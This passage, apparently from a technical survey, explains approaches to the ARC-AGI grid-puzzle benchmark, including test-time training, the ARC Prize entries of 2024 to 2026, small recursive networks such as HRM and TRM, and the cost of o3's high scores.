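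Variety in the training puzzles probably matters more than the number of examples per rule. Nishat's team trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 200 ARC-TGI generators. It solved 54.4% of new puzzles from the same generators but never more than 3.5% of the original ARC evaluation tasks. A version trained on grids of up to 15 by 15 cells solved 68.5% of small puzzles but 24.3% of larger ones, even though the rules were familiar. BARC's models, which trained on hundreds of thousands of machine-written puzzles, did much better on the evaluation tasks, but they were also almost five times as large, so variety alone does not explain the difference. Researchers still use both kinds of data. *DiARC* (2026) builds training examples with Hodel's generators, and the winning entry of the 2025 competition relied heavily on synthetic puzzles.

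### What each model solved

Li and colleagues tested their models on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts at each. The last column below, calculated from the scores, shows the largest share of tasks that both methods could have solved, given how much combining them raised the score.

| Training puzzles | Programs per task | Induction | Transduction | Combined | Solved by both, at most |
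|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, written by GPT-4o-mini | 2,048 | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% | 5.1% |
| 100,000, with descriptions by GPT-4 | 2,048 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% | 7.5% |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 30.5% | 19.3% | 37.5% | 12.3% |
| 400,000 | 20,000 | 38.0% | 29.1% | 47.9% | 19.3% |
| 400,000, plus test-time training | 20,000 | 38.0% | 39.3% | 54.4% | 22.9% |

In the first row, induction solved about 44 tasks, transduction 54 and the combination 78. At most about 20 tasks were therefore solved by both methods, which agrees with the paper's statement that most tasks solved by one method were not solved by the other. The overlap may be smaller, because the combination does not use a correct grid from transduction when the induction model gives a false positive.

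Two networks trained by the same method would also solve somewhat different tasks, since training involves chance. To check for this, Li's team trained many models from different random starting points. Models of the same type, whether induction or transduction, tended to solve the same tasks, but there was no such agreement between the two types. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.4% of the time.

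The overlap may have grown in the larger models. In the last row, transduction may also have solved up to 60% of the tasks that induction solved, so these scores no longer show that the two sets were mostly separate. Combining the methods still scored 15 percentage points higher than the better method alone.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra puzzles, because the number of programs per task rose at the same time. The last row adds test-time training, which updates a model's weights using the examples from the puzzle it is about to solve. This raised the transduction score by ten points.

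Li and colleagues described a score of 54.4% as approaching human level, comparing it with the 60.2% average for online workers in the H-ARC study. Gemini 3 Deep Think has since scored 96% on ARC-AGI-1.

### Why the methods suit different puzzles

Li's team used ConceptARC, a collection of ARC-style puzzles grouped by concept, to see which concepts suited each method. Induction did best on counting and similar concepts. Transduction did better on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical.

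Precision is part of the reason. Suppose a network predicts each cell correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. It would get every cell right in a 3 by 3 grid 91% of the time, but in a 20 by 20 grid less than 2% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, so this exaggerates the problem, but a correct program makes no such errors at any size. Programs also make it easy to carry out several steps in order, because each step works on the exact result of the last. ConceptARC puzzles each illustrate a single idea and rarely need several steps, which Li and colleagues think helps explain why transduction did well on them.

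Perceptual concepts are harder to put into code. A program could call a shape horizontal if it is wider than it is tall. This works for a clean bar, but a single stray cell above the bar can make the shape taller than it is wide. The programmer must decide which cells to ignore, and the next puzzle may need a different decision. A network that predicts the grid does not need an explicit definition.

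The methods differ because training is limited. According to the paper, a large enough network with unlimited training puzzles could in theory learn to predict whatever a program would compute. Among earlier comparisons, a 2017 study of program-writing networks found that induction worked better, while Cole's team favoured transduction with test-time training.

Neither method matched the human pattern of difficulty. All of Li's models scored above the human average on the 20% of tasks that people found hardest, and below it on the easiest 20%. Some rules are short in code but hard for people to see, and others are obvious to people but missing from the generated puzzles.

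### Reasoning models and the split

*ARC Prize 2024* reports that, at the end of 2024, the best entries that only wrote programs or only predicted the answer grid scored around 40%, and all the top systems combined both methods. Nishat's team trained three small models to do each, and writing a program beat predicting the grid every time (52.3% against 44.3%, 59.0% against 33.7%, and 16.1% against 0%). These tests used new puzzles from familiar generators, so they do not show which method is better on an unfamiliar rule.

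For larger models, the best evidence comes from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026). Land's system makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts work from a text version of the grids, some from a picture, and some by writing code. On the 130 public test inputs of ARC-AGI-2 that received all 29 attempts, code solved 18 that text did not, and text solved 7 that code did not. Fifteen inputs were solved by only one of the three methods: seven by code, six by pictures and two by text.

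One task requires following the edge of a shape. Code solved both of its test inputs, but none of the 18 attempts with text or pictures did. Another requires enlarging a small region of the grid. Seven of ten picture attempts solved it, compared with one of eight text attempts and none of eleven code attempts. The split between writing code and predicting the answer therefore persisted in some form, although code had more attempts than text, from a different mix of models.

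Land's combined system solved 72.9% of the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2 at $38.99 per task. The best single model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 54.2%. Gemini 3 Deep Think, working by itself, soon scored higher than the combined system, at $13.62 per task according to Vahdati and colleagues.

Reasoning models also make the two categories harder to apply. Land's text prompt instructs the model to infer the rule, explain it and then write the grid. This is induction in the sense that the model states a rule before it answers. But the model applies the rule itself and can misapply it, as with Berman's English instructions. It can test the rule on the demonstrations while it reasons, but it can make mistakes there too. Since late 2025, it has often been more useful to ask whether software outside the model executes the rule.

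The choice also arises in games, where a player has to predict what each move will do. *Tycho* (2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-3 that can write a program simulating the game's rules and test it against later moves. When direct reasoning is enough, the system chooses its next move without writing a program.

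## Training on each puzzle: the ARC Prize winners of 2024 to 2026

Test-time training raised the score of Li and colleagues' transduction model by ten points, and the winners of the ARC Prize competition in 2024 and 2025 relied on it. It suits the competition's rules, which exclude large commercial models and give each program only a few minutes per puzzle.

### An offline contest

The contestants' programs run offline on Kaggle's computers, so they can't send the puzzles to GPT, Claude or any other commercial model. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, an account of their own entry, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) report that a program has four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors, with 24 GB of memory each, and twelve hours for the 240 hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2. That is twelve minutes of one processor's time per task. The best program of 2025 cost about $0.20 per task, by ARC Prize's figures. A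 program's score is the share of test inputs it gets right in each task, averaged over all tasks.

To win ARC Prize, teams must release their own code under a licence that lets anyone use it freely, and must do so before they receive their official private scores. They may build on other people's models and code if those are open source too. The release rule affected the result in 2024, when the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). MindsAI, the team of Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, scored 55.5% but did not publish its code, so the first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

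The grand prize required a score of 85% on the private tasks within the computing limits, and nobody won it in 2024 or 2025. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* promised it to the top-scoring entry, because that was the last year the foundation would use ARC-AGI-2 for a contest.

### How a model trains on three demonstrations

A language model normally receives a puzzle's demonstrations only as input, and its weights stay the same. Test-time training also uses the demonstrations to update the weights. Training needs a known answer, which the test input lacks, so the usual solution is to hold out one demonstration as a mock test. If a puzzle has three demonstrations, the model sees two of them and the input of the third, and is trained to predict the third's output. Holding out each in turn gives three practice puzzles.

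That is still very little data, so the program augments it with extra versions of the puzzle, made by rotating, reflecting or recolouring its grids. A grid can be turned or flipped in eight ways, counting the one that leaves it unchanged. NVARC, the winning system of 2025, combines these with 16 recolourings to get 128 versions of each puzzle. Every grid within a version must be changed in the same way, or the pairs would contradict one another.

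Here is one version of the row-filling puzzle, with the second demonstration held out. The program rotated every grid a quarter turn clockwise and replaced blue (1) with 5 and red (2) with 8.

```
                  input      output

shown             0 0 0      0 0 5
                  0 0 5      0 0 5
                  0 0 0      0 0 5

mock test         8 0 0      8 0 0
                  0 0 0      8 0 0
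                  0 0 0      8 0 0
```

A model that has learned a rule only for colour 5 fails this mock test, because the held-out cell has colour 8. Training on many such versions pushes the model towards rules that ignore the particular colour, as the green test cell requires. This training doesn't settle whether the rule is "fill the row" or "fill the edge". The filled line runs along an edge however the program turns the grids, so both rules pass every mock test. The preference for rows has to come from what the model learned before it saw the puzzle.

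The model then practises on these versions. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the correct grid becomes more probable. Updating all the billions of weights for every puzzle would take too much time and memory, so contestants freeze them and train a small correction, a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If W is a table of weights in the model, the adapted model uses

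W + B × A

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. The shared dimension, called the rank, sets the size of the correction. With 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, W has about 6.6 million numbers. NVARC uses a rank of 256, so its correction to a table of that size has about 1.3 million. The program throws the correction away after each puzzle and starts the next one from the original model.

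Finally, the adapted model predicts the output for the real test input, again using several rotated and recoloured versions. The program reverses these changes on each predicted grid so that it can compare the answers.

The details of the training vary. According to Nguyen and Trinh, Akyürek and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on held-out demonstrations improves accuracy on ARC. NVARC puts all the demonstrations of a version of a puzzle into one sequence, in shuffled order, and trains on it once.

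Nguyen and Trinh's results agree with Li's, but their tests are small. On 30 puzzles made by their own generator, the NVARC model solved 2 without test-time training and 6 with it. On 18 real test inputs, it solved 2 without it and 3 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. They also ran the model on the hidden tasks without test-time training or the search that normally follows it, and had a larger model pick among its answers. This version scored 10.42%, compared with about 29% for the complete system, but we can't tell from this test how much of the difference is due to the training.

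Chollet's formula measures experience by information, and 128 altered versions of three demonstrations contain hardly more information than the three themselves. Training on them improves the model's skill while barely adding to its measured experience, which ought to count as efficient learning. But the developer has supplied some knowledge by deciding that a puzzle still makes sense when someone rotates it or swaps its colours. That knowledge belongs among the priors, and a system that had to discover it would have more to learn.

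### Choosing between candidate answers

Different versions of a test input often lead to different answers, and the rules allow only two answers per input. The ARChitects developed a way to find and rank candidate answers, which NVARC later adopted.

To find candidates, they use a depth-first search. A model that writes a grid one number at a time gives a probability to every possible next number, and taking the most likely number at each step can miss the most likely grid. Suppose the model gives 3 a probability of 0.55 for the first cell and 0 a probability of 0.45. If the best way to finish after the 3 has a probability of 0.5, the whole grid has a probability of 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275. If the best way to finish after the 0 has a probability of 0.9, that grid has a probability of 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, but a model that takes the most likely number at each step never reaches it because it has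 already written a 3. The search follows both branches and abandons a branch only when its probability so far drops below a threshold, which NVARC sets at 0.2. Since the probabilities of all possible grids add up to 1, no more than five can pass in any one version.

To rank the candidates, the ARChitects asked the model how probable each was in several versions of the puzzle, and multiplied the probabilities. Suppose two candidates got these:

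| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| rotated | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| recoloured | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| average | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| product | 0.0225 | 0.0048 |

B has the higher average, but A has the higher product by a wide margin. The product is usually the better guide because turning or recolouring a puzzle changes nothing essential, so a model that has found the rule should rate the right answer as plausible in every version. A wrong answer may score well in one version because of how the model reads grids. It reads them row by row, so two cells side by side are next to each other in its input, while two cells one above the other may be thirty numbers apart. The model can therefore follow a horizontal line more easily than a vertical one, and B's score of 0.02 in the rotated version suggests that its appeal depended on the orientation.

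Because the probabilities are multiplied, one very low value can push a candidate far down the ranking, even if the model simply misread that version. NVARC reduces this risk by also counting how often the search found each candidate. Its score is that count minus the average of the negative logarithms of the candidate's probabilities. Ranking by the average alone would give the same order as ranking by the product. If the three versions above were used for both search and scoring, the search would have found A three times and B twice, so A would score 3 − 1.26 = 1.74 and B would score 2 − 1.78 = 0.22. NVARC actually searches 16 versions of each test input and scores the candidates on 8 new ones.

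### From the ARChitects to NVARC

In 2024 this method scored 53.5% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The contest moved to ARC-AGI-2 the next year, and scores fell. The best of the 1,455 teams that entered scored 24.03%. Chollet and colleagues ranked the ARChitects second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%. By then the ARChitects had replaced their model with a masked-diffusion model, which starts from a grid of hidden cells and fills them in over several passes instead of writing the grid from beginning to end.

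Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget at NVIDIA built NVARC. They kept the ARChitects' general design and put most of their effort into what the model learned before the contest. They started from the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. They cut its vocabulary to 16 symbols, enough for the ten colours, the end of a row and a few markers, so that it could write only grids. Then they trained it on 3.26 million examples derived from 104,539 puzzles. About 90% of the examples were synthetic, based on puzzles that a language model had written along with the code behind them.

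The gain from synthetic puzzles is hard to reproduce. Nguyen and Trinh started from a later release of the NVARC model, which averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks. Further training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks raised the average to 31.72%. They also built 95,993 synthetic tasks from 12,000 rules. They used a program to keep only rules that behaved differently from every other rule on a fixed set of test grids, and only tasks whose examples ruled out the nearest competing rules. None of the models they trained on synthetic tasks beat the one trained on real tasks alone.

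In one of these experiments, a model trained for two days on 36,000 synthetic tasks went from solving 5.8% of new puzzles from the same generator to 61.7%, but on real ARC tasks it went from 9 correct answers out of 47 to 8. It had learned patterns specific to the generator, as the small models in Nishat and colleagues' study did. Nguyen and Trinh's main collection also had such patterns. Every input has six colours and a colour key along its border, and no output is larger than its input. NVARC's synthetic puzzles may have worked better because a language model trained on text about many subjects invents more varied puzzles, but nobody has tested the two collections side by side from the same starting point.

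### Four teams above 85%

On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The winner was Yi-Chia Chen, an AI researcher who entered with the Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit project in Vienna founded by the mathematician Simon Frieder. The project's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (Gerer, 2026), reports that her system scored 91.25%, running offline and using open-source AI. Partly solved tasks earn partial credit, so her score is equivalent to solving 109.5 of the 120 private tasks, compared with about 29 for NVARC a year earlier. Chen finished ahead of 3,542 other teams and came second in the separate contest on ARC-AGI-3's games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and that the four teams shared a bonus of $150,000.

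The hardware did not improve between the two contests, since NVARC worked under the same limits. Teams probably did not reach such scores by tuning their systems through repeated submissions either, because the scores they saw during the contest came from the semi-private tasks, while the final ranking used the private ones. The remaining explanations are better models and better ways of using them. Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which is broad enough to cover both NVARC and most systems that write programs. Chen and Frieder have published a paper on their method and released their code.

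Nguyen and Trinh's entry scored much lower, but it is a useful comparison because they ran three open models under the same limits and recorded 189 runs on the semi-private tasks.

| Model | How it solves a puzzle | Early score | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 4 billion parameters | trains on the demonstrations, then writes the grid | 28.96% | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 27 billion | reasons at length, then writes the grid and a program | 26.81% | 44.03% |
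| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125 billion | reasons at length, with a tool that checks programs | not given | 56.67% |

The scores for NVARC are averages of several runs. The same configuration varied by about two points from run to run, so a small lead means little, but the gaps between the three models are much larger. Of the three, only the two reasoning models did not update their weights on the test puzzles. In this entry, at least, better general reasoning helped more than training on each puzzle.

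Long reasoning is hard to fit into twelve hours. On the contest machine, Qwen3.8-27B writes about 490 tokens per second, or 21 million in a full run. The 240 tasks contain about 340 test inputs, so each gets about 62,000 tokens, enough for only one long attempt. Nguyen and Trinh tested the original model on the public tasks with a limit of 64,000 tokens. In 168 of 344 attempts it hit the limit and had to answer at once, and only 8% of those answers were right. When it finished by itself, it was right 62% of the time. But raising the limit to 88,000 tokens for every input lowered the score on the hidden tasks to 18.89%, because the program ran out of time before it reached some of them.

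They dealt with this partly by training. They had the model solve ARC tasks with known answers, kept the reasoning from 1,036 successful attempts, discarded attempts that rambled or gave up, and trained the model on the rest. When they trained it to produce the answer grid without reasoning, it scored only 2.08%. But most of the improvement came from how they used the time. The program starts a long first attempt on every input before it allows any second attempt. After each answer, the model also writes a Python program, and if that program reproduces the demonstrations, its output can serve as a second answer. This uses induction to check transduction, with little extra computation.

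The result, 44.03%, is close to the 42.36% that the foundation had measured for the unmodified model with no time limit. So the months of work mostly recovered, on four modest processors, an ability the model already had. This is a real engineering achievement, and the contest partly rewards efficiency, but it is not evidence that the entrants taught the model to reason better about ARC.

Memory was the main limit for the largest model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a mixture of experts, a network with many specialised parts, called experts, and a router that activates only a few of them for each token. Only 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters are active at any moment, so it runs quickly, but the machine still has to hold all of them in memory. Nguyen and Trinh removed the experts that mattered least for this kind of work, reducing each layer from 512 to 296. Together with other savings, this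 increased the machine's working memory from 0.55 million to 1.96 million tokens, so it could work on more puzzles at the same time. Choosing experts only by how often the router used them on ARC tasks reduced accuracy.

Nguyen and Trinh's best score is still 35 points below Chen's, on tasks that the foundation had matched for difficulty. Every entrant could download the same open models, and a strong model was evidently not enough for a high score. The teams above 85% must have found better models than Nguyen and Trinh's three or used those three much more effectively.

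## Small networks trained from scratch on puzzles

NVARC's developers started with a language model of four billion parameters and then trained it on puzzles. Since 2025, several researchers have instead trained much smaller networks from random weights, using only puzzles and no text. One of these networks has seven million parameters, and in 2025 it scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 than DeepSeek R1, a language model almost 100,000 times its size.

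### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters and solved about 40% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM trained on 960 tasks: the 400 public training tasks, 160 from ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks on which its developers tested it. It received only the demonstrations from the evaluation tasks, not the answers to the test inputs.

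HRM receives one input grid at a time, with a label that identifies the puzzle, so it never receives a puzzle's demonstrations and test input together. Suppose the row-filling puzzle, in which a single coloured cell spreads along its row, has the label 57. In training, the network learns to produce a blue row when given label 57 and the blue cell, and a red row when given label 57 and the red cell. In the test, it gets label 57 with the green cell. Each label corresponds to a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the network's weights, so the rule is stored partly in the list and partly in the network. Every rotated or recoloured version of a puzzle has its own label. A puzzle that was not in the training material has no label, and the network cannot solve it until someone trains it again.

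HRM is named for its two modules, one slow and one fast. HRM's developers compare the slow module to a planner. It updates rarely, and the fast one works out details between those updates. The developers took the idea from the different speeds at which parts of the brain work. After a short series of updates, HRM produces a grid and a score that determines whether it stops. If it continues, it starts another series from its current internal state. ARC Prize calls this repetition the outer loop.

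In August 2025 the foundation tested HRM on its semi-private tasks, where it solved 32% of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% of ARC-AGI-2. The foundation then changed one part of the system at a time to see which parts mattered. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer (the standard design behind language models) of the same size lowered the score by at most about five percentage points, some of which may be because HRM used more computation. The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one burst to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came during training. When tested with a single burst, a network trained with up to 16 bursts scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single burst.

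Augmentation was also important, though HRM needed fewer versions of each puzzle than its developers had made. It did nearly as well with 300 versions as with 1,000, and with 30 it came within 4% of its best score. The brain-inspired hierarchy, which had attracted most of the attention, contributed little.

### One round of the Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, took HRM apart and rebuilt it as the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, drops the biological account and gives HRM's two internal states a simpler meaning. One is the current answer, y. The other is a scratch state, z, which holds intermediate work and does not correspond to any grid. With x for the question (the input grid and its label), a round of training goes like this:

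1. Update the scratch state from the question, the current answer and the old scratch state: z ← net(x, y, z). Do this six times.
2. Update the answer from the old answer and the scratch state: y ← net(y, z).
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 twice more.
4. Turn y into a grid and compare it with the correct one. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference.
5. Keep y and z, and start the next round from there.

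The same two-layer network does both kinds of update. It receives x only when it updates the scratch state, which is enough to distinguish the two jobs. Each round applies the network 3 × (6 + 1) = 21 times. In training, each example gets up to 16 rounds, stopping early if the network predicts that its answer is already correct. In testing, the network always runs all 16 rounds. That makes 336 applications, or 672 layers in effect, from a network with only seven million weights.

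Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that the network needs both states, because without z it would have no record of how it reached its answer, and without y it would have to store the answer in z, its scratch space. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus with 1,000 training puzzles, TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles, compared with 71.9% for a version with a single state and 77.6% for one with seven.

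The largest gain on these Sudokus came from a change in training. HRM's training corrected only the last two of its six updates, which its developers justified with a theorem that applies once the states have stopped changing. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the states are still changing after so few updates. TRM's training corrects a whole cycle of steps 1 and 2, which raised its score from 56.5% to 87.4%.

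The gains on ARC were much smaller. TRM solved 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. The experiments that justify TRM's design all used Sudoku, so they are weak evidence about which parts help on ARC. Jolicoeur-Martineau says that nobody has explained why repeated updates help more than a larger network, and suspects that large networks overfit when there are so few examples.

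Other researchers have since tried to simplify the design further, as with the Simple Recursive Model, which keeps a single state (*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, 2026). Its developers suspect that y helps only because it gives the network access to earlier steps, so they replace y with information that the network computes once per round and adds to every update. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) raised HRM's score on the Sudokus from 54.5% to 96.9%, above TRM's, so the original gap between the two is weak evidence about the limits of HRM's design.

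### The shortest description of one puzzle

CompressARC, described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), trains a new 76,000-parameter network for each puzzle, using only that puzzle's grids, and takes the answer from the network's output.

The method uses the minimum description length principle, an old idea that the best explanation is the one that takes the least space to write down. For the row-filling puzzle, a program must print every grid, including the missing one, which it may fill in any way. It could store the grids cell by cell. The five known grids have 45 cells with ten possible colours each, so this takes about 150 bits. Or it could state the rule once and store, for each of the three pairs, only the position and colour of the single coloured cell. Each pair has 9 × 9 = 81 possibilities, for a total of about 19 bits plus the length of the rule. The second program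 also prints the missing grid, a green row, and would need an additional instruction to print anything else there. The shortest program should therefore tend to give the right answer.

Finding the shortest program is infeasible, because it would mean going through a huge number of candidates. Liao and Gu replace the search with a quantity that ordinary training can reduce step by step. Their network turns a block of random numbers, z, into a probability for each colour in each cell. The description length is then approximately

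KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(predicted cells, known cells)

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify z. It is zero if z can be pure noise, N(0, I), and it grows as training moves the distribution of z, N(μ, Σ), away from pure noise to store facts about the puzzle. The second term is the number of bits needed to correct the network's predictions. A known cell takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gives to the cell's correct value, so a cell at 0.5 takes one bit and a cell at 0.99 takes about 0.015. The missing grid is not counted, so the network can fill it with whatever its weights produce.

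After 2,000 training steps per puzzle, which took about 20 minutes, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks and 34.75% of the easier training tasks. A conventional network that Liao and Gu also trained on one puzzle at a time solved 0.75% of the evaluation tasks. Chollet and colleagues put CompressARC's score on ARC-AGI-2 at 4%, which the designers regard as noise.

Most of the difference must come from the design of the network. Liao and Gu built it so that rotating, reflecting or recolouring a puzzle changes its output in the same way, which makes augmentation unnecessary. They also gave it operations that suit grids. One shifts a pattern by a cell, and another adds up a row and copies the result to every cell in it, which is most of the row-filling rule. They looked at the training tasks when choosing these operations. In Chollet's terms, CompressARC has almost no experience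 but much prior knowledge, and its score indicates how much it can solve with that knowledge and about three examples.

### Plain transformers catch up

In 2026 ordinary transformers matched and then passed the recursive networks. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the independent developer mvakde, describes a small transformer trained for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model has no outer loop and does about as well as TRM. An earlier version, described in mvakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, scored 27.5% with 28 million parameters.

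The improvement came mainly from a more modern design, more varied data and doubling the number of layers from four to eight. This seems to conflict with TRM's result that two layers did better than four, though that result was for Sudoku. Two features mattered most in mvakde's tests. One gives every cell coordinates for its row, column and grid, so the network can tell which cells are above one another. The other is a label for each task, as in HRM. Without either, the score fell to 24%.

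Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports the best result of this kind on the public tasks, using a transformer with 75 million parameters. The company's researchers originally built the model to supply candidate grids for an evolutionary search, which a second network would guide by judging the candidates. The guided search did not work well, but the model that supplied the candidates did.

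The model reads a demonstration pair and the test input, then writes the output cell by cell, with coordinates for each cell. Its vocabulary has 14 symbols, ten for colours and four for structure. Training it to predict the next four symbols instead of one raised its score from about 70% to 76%, presumably because it has to plan ahead. At test time, it produces candidates from several augmented versions of the puzzle. Simple checks remove those that break a pattern shared by all the demonstrations, such as a fixed ratio between input and output sizes. The model then ranks the rest by the probability it assigns them across versions, much as the ARChitects did.

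Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one NVIDIA H100 processor. A faster version took 17 minutes and scored 44%, the same as TRM, which took about three days on four of these processors. Eight models together solved about 80%.

### Training on the puzzles in the test

These networks, like HRM and TRM, train on the demonstrations of the tasks in their test. Critics of mvakde's first model called this "training on test". mvakde replies that the phrase means training on the answers, which stay hidden, and that ARC gives every solver the demonstrations to learn from. ARC Prize has a rule that the test-taker must not know what the test will be. mvakde takes the test-taker here to be the developer, who should not design a system around particular evaluation tasks. ARC Prize agrees that HRM's training leaked nothing. mvakde's first model had also trained on the test inputs.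 mvakde considers that legitimate too, but stopped doing it, and the score went up.

mvakde accepts another objection as valid: these networks train on all the test puzzles at once, whereas a person meets them one at a time. The effect is large. When mvakde trained the network on each task separately, it solved 20% instead of 44%, the same as CompressARC. ARC Prize had run a milder version of this experiment by leaving out the 560 tasks that were not in the test, and HRM fell from 41% to 31%. The foundation guessed that training on each puzzle alone would bring it down to about 21%. It also concluded that most of HRM's score came from memorising solutions to the specific tasks in the test. If its guess is right, that conclusion is too strong, since about half of the score would depend on what the network learned from other puzzles.

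A system that has to retrain for every new set of puzzles is also awkward to use. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) tried to shorten retraining by first training a TRM on public tasks, then continuing on the hidden contest tasks. The advance training sped up learning considerably, but a model that scored 10% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 scored 6.67% on the hidden ones within the contest's time limit.

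The alternative is to train a network once and give it the demonstrations of each new puzzle as input. *BDH-CQ* (2026) does this with a network of 150 million parameters, trained on ARC-style puzzles that include Re-ARC and BARC's synthetic tasks but not the evaluation tasks. The network solved 29.5% of the public evaluation tasks, using less than a second of computing on each. That is very fast, but the network is twice the size of Cognizant's and solved well under half as many tasks.

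The two designs differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the training on test puzzles contributed. In a more controlled experiment, *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) trained TRM and VARC, a network based on image recognition, with five amounts of advance training and four amounts of training on each test task. More training on the test task raised both networks' scores in every case. VARC remained competitive with no advance training, but TRM depended much more on advance training. The paper argues that many published comparisons between designs are doubtful because the networks had different amounts of training.

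### Is scale unnecessary?

The table shows the scores on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and the reported scores on ARC-AGI-2.

| Network | Parameters | Trains on the test tasks' demonstrations | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | yes, one task at a time | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million, plus labels | yes | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| HRM | 27 million, plus labels | yes | 40.3% | 5.0% |
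| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | yes | about 76% | about 17% |
| *BDH-CQ* | 150 million | no | 29.5% | not given |

As mvakde points out, the reported sizes of TRM and HRM are misleading because they leave out the labels. TRM's label for each version of each puzzle is 512 numbers. With 960 puzzles and a thousand versions of each, the labels contain as many as 490 million adjustable numbers, compared with seven million in the network itself. mvakde compares the labels to a lookup table. Solving any one puzzle takes only the small network and a few of the labels, but training has to adjust the network and all the labels.

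Jolicoeur-Martineau compares TRM with language models that scored lower on ARC-AGI-1, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 37.0%. Those models had not trained on the puzzles' demonstrations, and their official scores come from the semi-private tasks, which are harder for some systems. HRM scored about nine points lower when ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private tasks instead of the public ones. But a language model may have seen the public tasks and their answers on the internet. A small network's score is easier to interpret as a measure of learning because its developer can list everything it trained on.

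Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that a substantial share of TRM's score depends on augmenting the test input and taking a majority vote among the answers. TRM takes this vote across a thousand versions of each puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2, whose rules combine several ideas, is a better test of scale. Cognizant's transformer fell from 76% to 17% on it, or to 22% with eight models. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 contest. The tasks behind that leaderboard are hidden, so this score is more convincing than any in the table. It is also higher than NVARC's winning score of 24.03% the year before, which came from a model more than fifty times as large. Under the same limits, however, Nguyen and Trinh reached 56.67% with a 125-billion-parameter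 model, and Chen won with 91.25%.

A small network can make up for a great deal of scale on puzzles whose format never changes, especially when it can train on the puzzles it has to solve. Cognizant claims only that scale is not the sole source of ability, and says that such models cannot replace large language models across every task. Its transformer has symbols only for grids. The large models that lead on ARC-AGI-2 also write software and answer questions in ordinary language, and they solve new puzzles without being retrained.

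## OpenAI's o3 and the cost of high scores on grid puzzles

Large language models did badly on ARC until the end of 2024. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and after four years of scaling up, GPT-4o scored 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation test a preview of o3, its new reasoning model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview solved 75.7% of the semi-private tasks at one computing setting and 87.5% at a much more expensive one.

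### Six attempts or a thousand

The settings differed in the number of samples per task, a sample being one complete attempt at the puzzle.

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private tasks solved | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation tasks solved | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens per semi-private task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per semi-private task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
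| Cost per semi-private task | about $27 | $4,560 |

On the semi-private tasks, an attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens at either setting, so the extra money paid for more attempts rather than longer ones. With about 172 times as much computing, the model failed 12% or 13% of the tasks instead of 24%. It still failed about 9% of the public tasks, which the foundation considered straightforward for people.

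The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, quoted in *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, called the score "a very impressive leap in performance", but cautioned that outsiders knew little about how o1 and o3 work.

### Training on the public tasks

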